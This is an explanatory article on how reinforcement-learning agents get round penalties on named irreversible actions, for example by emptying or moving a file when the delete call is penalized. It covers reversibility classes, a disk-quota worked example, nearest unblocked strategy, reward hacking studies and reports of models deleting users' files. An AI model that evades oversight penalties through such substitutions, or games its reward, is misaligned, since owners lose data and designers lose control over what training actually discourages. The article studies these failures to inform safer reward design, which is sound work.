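# How agents avoid penalties on irreversible actions by using equivalent actions that are not penalized

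## How training penalizes deletion and sending

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a command line, a file editor or an email account, and carries out the calls the model makes. Some of these calls are hard to undo. A deleted file may have no backup, and a sent email stays in the recipient's inbox. Developers therefore sometimes subtract reward during training when an agent makes such a call. The easiest penalty to write depends on the tool's name, so it misses an agent that destroys a file's contents by emptying the file instead of calling the delete tool. Training can produce this behavior, called substitution, in which an agent replaces a penalized action with an unpenalized one that brings about the same change.

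### What an agent does in training

*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,255 practice tasks for agents that work on a command line, with file operations as the largest category. At each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and writes either one command or a signal that it has finished. The command is a tool call, a request to run a named operation with certain arguments. The software runs it inside a container (a sealed-off imitation of a computer) and returns the output to the model. The container keeps running between turns, so a file that the agent removes at turn 3 is still missing at turn 12. The state is everything in the container at a given moment, including its files, settings and running programs.

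An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In *Endless Terminals*, an episode ends when the agent signals completion or reaches its limit of 16 turns or about 16,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). A program runs the tests, which the agent has never seen, only after the episode ends. The reward, which is the episode's score, is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, with no partial credit.

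The policy is the probability the model gives to each possible action, based on what it has seen so far. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by having the agent make many attempts and adjusting the model so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more probable. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) defines the goal as the policy with the highest expected reward at the end of the episode. Nobody tells the agent which command was right. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from solving 10.7% of held-out tasks to 53.3% in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments.

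A score of 1 means little if the task was so easy that every attempt earns it. Many developers therefore compare several attempts at the same task. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training agents. (Gandhi and colleagues used an older one, PPO, though they too sampled 16 attempts per task.) GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, for N attempts with rewards R_1 to R_N, as

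A_i = (R_i − mean of the N rewards) / (standard deviation of the N rewards)

If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. In the standard version, every step of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If the successful attempt deleted somebody's notes along the way, the update makes the deletion more likely, along with the attempt's other steps.

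When all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This weakness is why Li and Shi (2026) add penalties to the reward in *RLVP*.

### Why deleting and sending cost extra

Agents also have clear reasons to be cautious outside training. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on guarding tool-calling agents, describes the hazard as asymmetric because one mistaken call can undo hours of correct work, and later reasoning cannot repair the damage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, warns that an innocent request such as "clean the folder" can hide an operation that loses data.

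In July 2026 OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted users' files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who explained that most often the model had full access and no sandbox, tried to set up a temporary directory, and deleted the user's home directory by mistake. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare, according to The Decoder, but two developers had already complained publicly about files they could not recover.

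Sending is also irreversible. A message gives information to people the sender does not control, and an apology does not remove it. Li and Shi consider agents that phone banks and companies on a customer's behalf, where nobody can replay a call that went wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "high-stakes communication" separately, next to financial transactions, in its tests of whether a model asks the user for confirmation.

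Deleting files or sending mail does no lasting harm in a training container, because the developer can discard the container after the episode and start the next attempt from a fresh copy, and a simulated mail server delivers to nobody. The agent is therefore penalized for a loss only through the reward, and a reward for task success covers only what the tests examine. The tests in *Endless Terminals* check for the results the task requires, such as a new file with the right contents or a changed setting. Unless a test also checks that neighbouring files survived, an attempt that completes the task but deletes those files scores the same 1 as an attempt that leaves them alone.

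*Tmax* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, describes a case where deleting files did affect the score. The trained agent accidentally deleted the documents from which it was supposed to extract invoice data. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand. The attempt scored 0. But the task depended on these documents, and a test of the invoice table would probably not have penalized the deletion of files that the task did not need.

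Destructive actions also often take fewer steps than careful ones, as when an agent clears a directory instead of finding out which of its files matter to someone. Li and Shi argue that breaking rules often raises the apparent success rate because shortcuts resolve a case sooner, and in their experiments, agents trained only on the outcome broke such rules in nearly every episode. OpenAI noticed something similar in its coding models, which were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they found edits a user had made in the meantime. Developers can treat this as a defect of the training environment. Anthropic, for example, reports renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that give models an incentive to misbehave.

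### The name-based penalty

The most direct repair is to put a price on the call:

R = R_task − λ · 1[action name is on list F]

R is the final reward that the training algorithm uses. R_task is the reward for the task itself, such as the 1 or 0 from the tests. F is the designer's list, written in advance, of tool or command names that count as dangerous. An action on that list is a flagged action. 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. λ is the size of the deduction, in the same units as the task reward. If an episode contains several flagged actions, the designer can deduct λ for each one. The penalty term does not include the state of the files.

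Within a group of attempts, the deduction separates attempts that earn the same task reward. Suppose that all four attempts succeed and one of them called delete. Without the penalty, all four advantages are zero. With λ = 0.5, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, so the attempt with the deletion gets an advantage of about −1.73 and the others get about +0.58 each. A λ of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the deduction. The size matters when the attempts also differ in task success, and it always matters in variants that leave out the division. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used such a variant, called Dr. GRPO, with eight attempts per task.

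A large λ is also risky. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training can produce agents that avoid tools altogether, even when a tool would help.

Rewards based on function names and command patterns are common in this field. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a small model when the names of the functions it calls match the expected ones, and scales the reward down when the model makes more calls than expected. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), the agent loses reward for running the same command a third time in a row, or for running commands that only wait or do nothing. The scheme uses only deductions so that the agent cannot gain reward by padding an episode with approved steps.

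Li and Shi's penalty comes closest to the formula. Their rule engine, a fixed program, deducts λ when the agent issues a destructive command. It checks both the action and the state just before it, so it can penalize a call that comes too early and allow the same call later. The simplest penalty of this kind depends only on the action's name.

Other developers rely less on an action's name when deciding what to penalize. Tu and Tu compute the reward from eight weighted terms, including 0.60 for task success, a deduction of up to 0.75 for attempting blocked actions, and a deduction of 0.12 for forbidden reads. They check each action before it runs and then check its observed effects. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model if those edits were still there at the end.

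Comparing a name with a list is appealing because it takes almost no computing time and requires no copy of the file system. Training multiplies that saving. Each of Tu and Tu's runs generated 12,000 episodes of up to 20 tool calls each, so there were up to 240,000 calls to judge per run.

The check is also deterministic, so the same call always gets the same deduction, and the agent can't change it with persuasive text. An alternative is to have a language model read the episode and decide whether the agent behaved badly. Li and Shi tried this in a customer-service setting, using the agent's own model as the judge. The judge caught every violation, but about 6% false alarms made it useless as a training signal. A fixed rule with the same penalty structure worked.

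A list is also easy to audit. A reviewer can read F in a few minutes and trace any deduction in the training log to the call that caused it. However, someone has to extend the list whenever the agent gets new tools. *POLAR* relies on a similar hand-written catalogue, which records how each tool's effects can be reversed and also has to be extended for each new set of tools.

Finally, because the rule fires at a particular call, the designer can penalize that call alone. The penalty as written above lowers the score of the whole episode, so every step shares in it. Li and Shi instead place −λ on the tokens of the offending action, which makes that action less probable in its context while the other steps of a successful attempt still become more probable. On one set of file-handling tasks, where they combined penalties with credits for good steps, the agent also needed twice as many episodes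 to learn when these signals were folded into a single episode score.

### The disk-quota example

In a hypothetical case, an agent that manages a shared disk must bring it back under its storage quota. One large file put the disk over the limit, but the file belongs to someone else and has no backup.

Success pays 10 and failure pays 0. Each tool call costs 0.1, to discourage dawdling; Tu and Tu likewise include a small deduction for the number of actions. The designer has put one name on list F, delete, and has set λ at 5. With n for the number of calls in the episode, the reward is

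R = R_task − 0.1 · n − 5 · 1[the agent called delete]

The agent can free the space in three ways.

| Way of freeing the space | Calls | On list F? | Chance of success | Contents of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | 1 | Yes | 100% | Lost |
| Empty the file by overwriting it | 2 | No | 100% | Lost |
| Ask the owner, then compress files | 6 | No | 70% | Kept |

Asking fails in three out of ten cases, because the owner does not reply or compression saves too little space. The six calls lower the agent's reward whether or not asking works.

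## When two actions count as equivalent and when an effect counts as irreversible

In the disk-quota example, the owner loses the same data whether the agent deletes the file or empties it, so the two actions are equivalent in an everyday sense. An exact definition must also specify what has to match afterwards, how closely, and at what moment.

### From the same next state to the same loss

The strictest definition comes from work on exploration. An agent that presses all its buttons equally often will visit some places too much if several buttons lead to the same place. To correct for this, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, collect the actions that duplicate a given action a in a given state s:

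R(s, a) = {b ≠ a : f(s, b) = f(s, a)}

Here f gives the next state, so the set contains every other action that leads from s to the same next state as a. If transitions are random, two actions are equivalent only when each possible next state has the same probability under both. Equivalence depends on the state, so two calls can have the same effect in one folder and different effects in another.

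Deleting a file and emptying it are not strictly equivalent, because they leave the computer in different states. Deletion removes the file's entry from the folder, while emptying keeps the entry, with its owner and permissions, and reduces the file's size to zero. On a real computer, hardly any two commands are strictly equivalent, since a different timestamp or line in the command history is enough to make the states differ. A designer who relied on strict equivalence would therefore find almost no substitutes for deletion.

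The usual way to weaken the definition is to group states and ignore differences within a group. Researchers do this with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an environment, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MDP homomorphisms, which shrink an MDP by merging interchangeable state-action pairs. An agent can then learn in the smaller model and apply what it learned to the full one.

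*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives two conditions for merging a state-action pair (s, a) with another pair (t, b). The pairs must earn the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of states. The actions may have different names. In Rosas's walking example, "advance the free leg" means a command to the right leg when the left one is planted, and to the left leg when the right one is planted. Similarly, a delete call is equivalent to a move on a computer that keeps deleted files in a recovery folder, but it destroys the file on a computer without one.

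Suppose each group contains the states that agree on two features, the free disk space and the documents people can still read. Deleting and emptying then always lead to the same group. But the condition on rewards fails, because the designer has attached a penalty of 5 to only one of the two action names. In *Using Forwards-Backwards Models to Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2022) merge different actions that lead to the same next state, which requires them to assume that the reward depends only on that state. They warn that their method does not suit settings where different actions carry different penalties. A name-based penalty creates such a setting, so a definition of substitution has to leave out the reward and compare only effects.

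It also needs a tolerance. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls exact equivalence between states "too stringent", since any difference in reward, however small, separates two states completely. The remedy proposed there is a distance in place of the yes-or-no relation. That distance compares the same action in both states, and Rosas gives a later version that compares actions with different names:

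δ((s, a), (t, b)) = c_r · |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + c_p · W_ρ(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, b))

The first term is the difference in reward, and the second is the difference in where the actions lead. P(·|s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s. ρ is the distance between two states, and W_ρ extends it to probability distributions. W_ρ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each action has only one possible next state, W_ρ is the distance between the two next states. The weights c_r and c_p can be zero or more, and setting c_r to zero removes the reward term.

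With c_p set to 1 and both actions taken from the same state, this gives a usable definition. Actions a and b are functionally equivalent in state s, within a tolerance ε and over a horizon of H steps, if

W_ρ(P_H(·|s, a), P_H(·|s, b)) ≤ ε

P_H is the probability distribution over states H steps later if everyone behaves the same way in the meantime. ρ depends only on the features people care about. Either action may be a short sequence of calls, since emptying the file takes two.

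Let ρ be the share of the owner's content that is readable in one state and missing in the other. Deleting a document and emptying it are then at distance 0, while deleting it and losslessly compressing it are at distance 1. Wiping all but one page of a twenty-page document is at distance 0.05 from deletion. With a tolerance of zero, this would count as a different action from deletion, and so would wiping all but a single line. With a tolerance of 0.1, it counts as the same action. Each candidate has to be compared with the flagged action itself, because small differences can add up across a chain of comparisons. For example, keeping 12% of a document is within 0.1 of keeping 5%, which is within 0.1 of deletion, but keeping 12% is not within 0.1 of deletion.

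The horizon matters when comparing deleting a file with emptying it, because the filename that emptying leaves behind can have consequences later. Suppose a program copies the file to another office every night. If the file has been deleted, the program stops with an error and somebody notices. If it has been emptied, the program overwrites the good copy with the empty file. Emptying therefore looks as bad as deleting one step after the call, but is worse a day later. In other cases, keeping the filename is useful. A program that writes to a log may crash if the log is deleted, and emptying the log is the normal way to free the space.

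Whether deleting a file and emptying it count as equivalent therefore depends on ρ, and choosing ρ is a judgment about the people affected. A designer should choose ρ before looking at what the agent did, because afterward it is easy to find some feature, such as a filename, on which any two actions differ.

### Cost, time and who can undo the effect

A simple definition would call an action reversible if some later actions restore the earlier state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) adds a stronger notion, uniform reversibility, in which one fixed sequence of actions undoes the effect whatever the earlier state was. The difference explains why overwriting destroys information. Any lost document could in principle be restored by retyping it, but only by someone who knows what the text was.

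Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) state in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* that if an action changes something its preconditions leave open, different earlier states can become the same later state, and no single undo procedure can then restore whichever one came before. For example, emptying a file reduces a letter and a tax return alike to zero bytes, and unless a copy survives elsewhere, nothing on the disk shows which one was there.

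Canonaco and colleagues focus mainly on the cost of undoing an action. They count an action as reversible within a budget k if recovery costs no more than k. In their example, a shopping agent orders the item in its cart, and undoing the order means getting the item back into the cart. Before the order ships, this costs 3, one each for cancelling, searching and adding the item again. After it ships, it costs 12, including 10 for the return. With a budget of 5, the order is therefore reversible only until it ships.

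They also distinguish the least effort recovery could take from the effort that guarantees it. In the example, the item may sell out while the agent is adding it back, so the agent has to search again. Under their assumptions, the agent will eventually succeed, but there is no upper limit on the effort required. A designer who wants to prevent losses is safer using the guaranteed figure.

Whether an effect counts as irreversible depends on how long recovery is allowed to take. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes an agent that waits up to K steps after each action for the earlier state to return, and counts the action as reversible only if it does. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the probability of recovery within K steps. The right K depends on when the people involved need the earlier state back. For example, restoring a contract from a backup on Thursday doesn't help people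 who needed to sign it on Wednesday.

Whether an effect is reversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery. A practitioner can repair a broken vase, but an agent moving at random almost never will. On a company network, reversibility often depends on permissions, such as when an administrator can restore last night's backup but the agent cannot.

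*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the full earlier state. Whoever took the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Sending mail fails the last requirement, whatever happens to the stored copy. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, puts such cases in a separate category, "agent-reversible", where the software can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have seen the effect.

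An effect is irreversible if it cannot be undone with acceptable effort and expense within the time that matters to the people affected. The loss of the file in the disk-quota example qualifies under any reasonable limit on effort and expense, because the file has no backup and its owner may not be able to recreate it.

### The four reversibility classes

Many effects can be only partly undone. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions into four classes to work out the consequences of a user changing the instructions halfway through a task. They borrow the idea from databases, where a long transaction that fails midway must be undone step by step. The last column of the table applies their classes to a single operation, overwriting a document.

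| Class | Meaning | Example from Zhai and colleagues | Overwriting a document belongs here if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The world does not change | Reading a file | The new text is identical to the old |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Setting a flag, then unsetting it | The agent can restore the old text from a version history |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | The owner can rewrite the text from notes in an afternoon |
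| Irreversible | No remedy, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting unique data without a backup | It was the only copy and nobody remembers it |

The name of the idempotent class is misleading. Zhai and colleagues define the class in words as actions that leave the world unchanged, but their formula defines it as actions that have the same effect when done twice as when done once. Emptying a file changes the world but still satisfies the formula, because emptying it again changes nothing further, so the verbal definition is the one to use.

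Zhai and colleagues assign each tool one class in advance, and the last column shows why this is a problem. Their own examples have the same problem. They class deleting a file, paired with creating one, as reversible and deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible, although both are the same call.

Waghmare and Sufi tested how much the surroundings affect whether an action can be undone. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file undid an agent's edit on all four test files if nobody had changed the file since the edit. When a colleague had meanwhile edited another paragraph, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work on all four, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it. In another test, they closed a browser tab that contained unsaved writing. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari,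 and a rich-text editor came back empty in all three browsers. These results show that a tool's name does not determine an action's reversibility class, but the tests were small, used made-up files and were chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't show how often recovery fails in practice.

People also disagree about a tool's class even when they know the tool. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and agreed with the pair's draft list on 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the list did. The reasons included different assumptions about who might have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery.

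Researchers disagree, for example, about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class. Both classifications are defensible, but for different emails. If an email gives the wrong meeting time, a correction repairs the mistake, because only the recipients' beliefs on the day matter. If it contains everyone's salaries, a correction doesn't help, because the harm depends on who has read them. As with equivalence, the class depends on which features people care about.

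### Four events that look alike in a log

Suppose that a training log shows an agent emptying a large file. At least four explanations fit that entry.

An agent that emptied a file may have done so to free disk space in a run where deletion is penalized. If the file was the only copy, this is evasion, because the substitute action causes the loss the penalty was meant to prevent. If the agent first saved a compressed copy where the owner can find it, emptying the original is a safer replacement that the designer would welcome. The agent may also have meant to empty a different file and got the path wrong, which makes it an accident. Or the file may have been a log that the software empties every week, in which case emptying it was routine.

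Three tests help separate these cases. The loss test uses the definition of functional equivalence above to compare the actual outcome with the one the flagged action would have produced. It has to cover the whole episode because the compressed copy appears elsewhere in the log.

The penalty test is whether the agent would have made the same choice without the penalty. Nobody can tell from a single episode, but a developer can train the same model with and without the penalty, start both versions from the same states, and count how often each one takes each action. Suppose the agent trained without the penalty deletes the file in 90 of 100 attempts and empties it in 2, while the agent trained with the penalty deletes it in 3 and empties it in 85. The penalty then accounts for about 83 of the 85 cases of emptying, though the comparison doesn't show which 83. Training runs also differ by chance,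 so the comparison needs several runs of each kind.

The reasoning test checks whether the agent wrote about the penalty before it acted. Writing "deleting costs points, so I will empty it instead" is strong evidence that the penalty influenced the choice. If the agent didn't mention the penalty, that is only weak evidence that the penalty had no influence. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring choices more probable whether or not the model writes down a reason, and the agent may never have received a description of the reward.

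| | Same loss as the flagged action? | Did the penalty make it more likely? | Does the reasoning mention the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Safer replacement | No, much smaller | Yes | Sometimes |
| Accident | Often | Usually not | Rarely |
| Ordinary work | Nobody loses anything they want | No | Rarely |

Evasion and safer replacement differ only in whether the irreversible loss still happens. A developer who searches the agent's reasoning for mentions of the penalty will therefore flag safer replacements as well as evasion.

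Accidents are harder to identify, because they can cause any amount of damage. One clue is that an accidental loss often doesn't raise the agent's score. The agent in *Tmax* that deleted its own source documents ended with a reward of 0, so the deletion gained it nothing. A penalty can also cause accidents if it makes the agent switch from a familiar delete tool to a script that it uses badly. Such a case passes the penalty test but is still an accident.

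Some substitutions are harmless. Suppose a penalty on deleting files leads an agent to empty a folder of temporary files instead. The two actions are equivalent and the penalty changed the agent's choice, but nobody wanted the files, so deleting them should not have been penalized.

### Archiving an email instead of deleting it

An agent has to clear an inbox, and the designer has put the delete tool on list F. The agent archives everything instead, so the messages leave the inbox but the owner can still search for them.

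Archiving and deleting messages are equivalent if ρ includes only the number of messages in the inbox, but far from equivalent if it also includes whether the owner can find an old message. The loss test therefore gives evidence against evasion. If the agent would have deleted the messages without the penalty, archiving is a safer replacement, and the penalty worked as intended. If it would have archived them anyway, as many people do, archiving is ordinary work. Both conclusions hold even if the agent's reasoning mentions that deletion loses points.

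Whether archiving is a safe alternative to deletion depends on the mail system. If the archive erases its contents after 30 days, archiving is safe over a horizon of a week but amounts to delayed deletion over two months. If the penalty led the agent to delete messages this way, the agent evaded the penalty, even though it used the tool the designer hoped it would use. The same applies to moving files to a place where somebody will later discard them.

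The owner may also have wanted the messages permanently deleted, for instance because they contain a former client's medical details. In that case, archiving them fails the task because a copy remains, and the penalty has discouraged the right action. It would be a mistake to call the result "safer."

### Whether evasion requires intent

The word "evasion" suggests a purpose, and there is a reasonable case for requiring one. Suppose one agent has worked out that the penalty depends on the tool's name, while another has only picked up a habit of emptying files. Their logs may be identical at first. If the developer then adds emptying to the list of penalized actions, the first agent can look for a third route at once, and it could use the same knowledge in other settings. The second would have to stumble on a new route through further training, so the two agents' logs may soon look very different.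 A definition that ignores intent puts both agents in the same category, even though this difference matters most for predicting what they will do.

One argument against requiring intent is that the owner loses the same file either way. Training can also produce the behavior without intent, if some attempts happen to empty the file and score higher than attempts that delete it. Requiring intent would exclude all of these cases, and the developer would still have to fix the same faulty reward under a different label. The loss and the effect of the penalty can both be measured, but intent is hard to establish because the main evidence is what the model writes about its own choices, which can be incomplete or absent.

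The second argument is a stronger basis for a definition. Evasion requires an equivalent loss and a penalty that made the choice more likely, but not a motive. Intent is still worth investigating separately because it is relevant to how far the behavior will spread.

One test is to tell the trained agent, without further training, that emptying files now loses points too. An agent acting from habit will probably keep emptying them, while one that takes the announcement into account will do something else. If it writes to the owner, it may have understood that people want the file kept. If it finds another way to destroy the contents, it is responding to the list of penalties.

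## Why a penalty on named actions favours unnamed equivalents

A name-based penalty makes one way of producing an effect more expensive, while the task reward goes on paying for the effect. It pushes an agent toward substitution when four premises hold:

1. The task reward still pays for the effect of the flagged action.
2. An action missing from the list produces the same effect.
3. That action costs the agent little more than the flagged one.
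4. Training can find it.

If all four are true, the penalty changes the agent's method and leaves the loss as it was.

The premise about the task reward nearly always holds, because designers penalize actions that the task reward gives agents a reason to take. In the disk-quota example, emptying a file frees as much space as deleting it, so both actions receive the same task reward.

A real computer offers many unlisted routes to the same result. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, reports that some practice tasks accidentally left the correct solution within reach. Agents recovered it from version histories, leftover build folders, spare copies of the source code, packaged archives and software caches. In one early run, 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks did this, as did 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Nobody had penalized any of these routes,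 so the agents weren't using them to avoid a penalty, but they found several ways to the same reward without being shown any.

As for cost, the extra call needed to empty the file takes away only 0.1 points, in a task that pays 10.

The premise about training is the easiest to doubt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. The model with reinforcement learning showed substantially more reward hacking, or raising the score in ways the designers did not intend. But a comparison of one pair of models can't establish how often training leads an agent to use a substitute for deletion, which depends largely on how often the agent tries the substitute to begin with.

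### The disk-quota example in numbers

Without a penalty, deleting the file is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 and emptying it is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Asking the owner is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.6 = 6.4 on average. A penalty of λ = 5 on the delete tool lowers the value of deleting the file to 4.9 and leaves the other two values unchanged.

Turning these values into behavior requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. A common one is that it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(value):

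P(a) = exp(value of a) / sum of exp(value) over all actions

Under this rule, an action worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Trained agents don't necessarily follow it exactly, but it describes an agent that prefers the highest-scoring action and sometimes tries others.

| Reward scheme | Delete | Empty | Ask | File destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51.7% | 46.8% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
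| 5 for calling delete | 0.7% | 96.1% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 50 for calling delete | about 0% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 5 for losing the content, by any route | 15.7% | 14.2% | 70.2% | 29.8% |

Delete calls would fall from about half of all episodes to under 1%, so a developer who counts them might conclude that the penalty had worked, even though the owner would hardly notice a difference.

Multiplying the penalty by ten barely helps, because λ does not affect the choice between emptying and asking. Emptying is worth 3.4 points more than asking, so the agent chooses it about 30 times as often. When a larger penalty makes deletion less likely, the freed probability is split between emptying and asking in the same 30-to-1 ratio.

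The contrast is sharper for an agent that always takes the action with the highest reward after the penalty. It switches from deleting to emptying when λ is above 0.1, but no value of λ makes it ask.

Now suppose the designer subtracts 5 points for the lost content, whichever action caused the loss. Deleting is then worth 4.9, emptying 4.8 and asking 6.4, and the probability of asking rises to about 70%. Raising the penalty now has an effect too. At 10 points, the agent asks more than 99% of the time. An outcome-based penalty requires measuring the loss, which brings its own difficulties, but the agent can no longer avoid it by switching tools.

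*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a penalty with a similar structure for a different purpose. The agent loses reward whenever the environment returns an observation it has already seen in the episode. If every impossible action produces the same error message, the agent receives the same penalty for any impossible action after the first. The penalty therefore discourages the whole class of impossible actions, because it depends on the observation the environment returns.

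The table shows the agent's final behaviour, but the agent may behave differently earlier in training. While nearly all attempts still delete the file, the average reward in a group is close to 4.9. Attempts that ask the owner average 6.4 and attempts that empty the file earn 9.8, so both beat the average and become more likely. As emptying becomes more common, the average rises toward 9.8. Once it passes 6.4, asking earns less than the average and becomes less likely. A developer who checks early may see the agent starting to ask owners and not realise that training is about to reverse this.

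### Nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, calls the general pattern "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a designer who sees that an AI favours some bad option X and adds a penalty meant to exclude X. The AI's next-best option may then be the one that most resembles X without triggering the penalty.

A thought experiment illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, the programmers add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin. It turns to cocaine, so they penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it begins to research an unscheduled drug. They penalize administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the penalty to machines, it plans to pay humans, and later to run an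 advertising campaign. The programmers patch only what they have just seen, while the AI gains options that nobody had considered as it becomes more capable.

One of the preconditions Arbital lists for this is that something searches for options by their results. In the file deletion example, an agent in training meets this condition even if it never plans, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour scored well more probable.

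The problem also depends on the domain being too rich for anyone to list every action that is nearly equivalent to the penalized one. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who penalizes playing in the centre square can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The designer can't do this check for a command line with a scripting language. An agent with four fixed tools and no way to write scripts is much closer to tic-tac-toe, so a list of named actions may be complete.

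The remaining precondition for Yudkowsky's problem is that the designer cannot state exactly what counts as a good result. Chess programs avoid the problem because the rules define checkmate, so nobody has to patch a list of bad ways to win. File loss is harder to define than checkmate but easier to define than human happiness. A designer can write a serviceable test for whether the owner's content is still readable somewhere, although choosing which features matter takes judgment. Penalizing deletion by name is therefore an avoidable case of the problem, since the designer could penalize something closer to the real concern.

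He recommends letting an AI act only within categories that people have actively approved. Approving tools by name would repeat the original mistake. Any useful list of approved tools for an office agent includes one that writes files, and the agent could use it to destroy a document by overwriting it with nothing. The approval would have to cover effects, such as which folders the agent may change.

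A commenter called Paul doubts that the problem will arise in practice. He argues that nobody sensible will build a system that maximizes an explicit goal with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, because such a design looks doomed. But a task reward minus λ for each item on list F has this form, and developers of tool-using agents do train with rewards like it. Their agents are far weaker than those in the debate, though, and if a penalty fails in a training container, the developers can fix it the next day.

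### Lengthening the list

Adding emptying to list F solves the problem if the agent has only these three options. With λ = 5 on both tools, deleting is worth 4.9, emptying 4.8 and asking 6.4, the same values as under the penalty for lost content. A list that covers every destructive action is equivalent to an outcome-based penalty.

But suppose the agent can also use three calls to move the file to a place where the system will soon erase it. The move is worth 9.7. The agent then destroys the file 96.5% of the time, mostly by moving it, even with deleting and emptying both on the list. More generally, a reliable route of n calls is worth 10 − 0.1n, which is more than asking is worth when n is 35 or less. The designer would have to find and list every destructive route of 35 calls or fewer before asking became the best choice.

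Stuart Armstrong describes the same repeated patching in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one, and the designers forbid each colour in turn.

A commenter on the post cites a real case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required some ships to stay behind the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleets used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged front-line ships. The tournament's directors made this swap slower from 1982 on. Lenat wrote that the changed rules created more loopholes than they closed, including one where a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

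Two experiments with language models test growing lists more systematically. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 72 systems of rules. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations whose loopholes legislators or courts had later addressed. They removed the historical fixes and trained a model to write high-scoring strategies. Whenever the model found a loophole, they added a patch to a list it could read, and strategies that violated the list earned nothing. The model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes without being told to look for them.

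Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five environments, and new loopholes kept appearing throughout even as the list of penalties grew, although the best scores came early. Many patches restricted the visible wording of a strategy, and the model changed the wording but kept the underlying method. Increasing the multiplier on the score's negative terms from 0 to 20 delayed the first loophole but left the total number of loopholes largely unchanged. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 has a similar effect in the disk-quota example. In the study, one model wrote plans in a simulation and a second model scored them. No tool-using agents took part, so the results support this mechanism but do not measure it for file deletion.

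In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a list of penalties can help. They trained models to write counselling replies and short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. Every five training steps, another language model read a sample of the output and could add one penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge model then applied the whole list to every response. On an outside test of counselling quality, the model ended at 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them.

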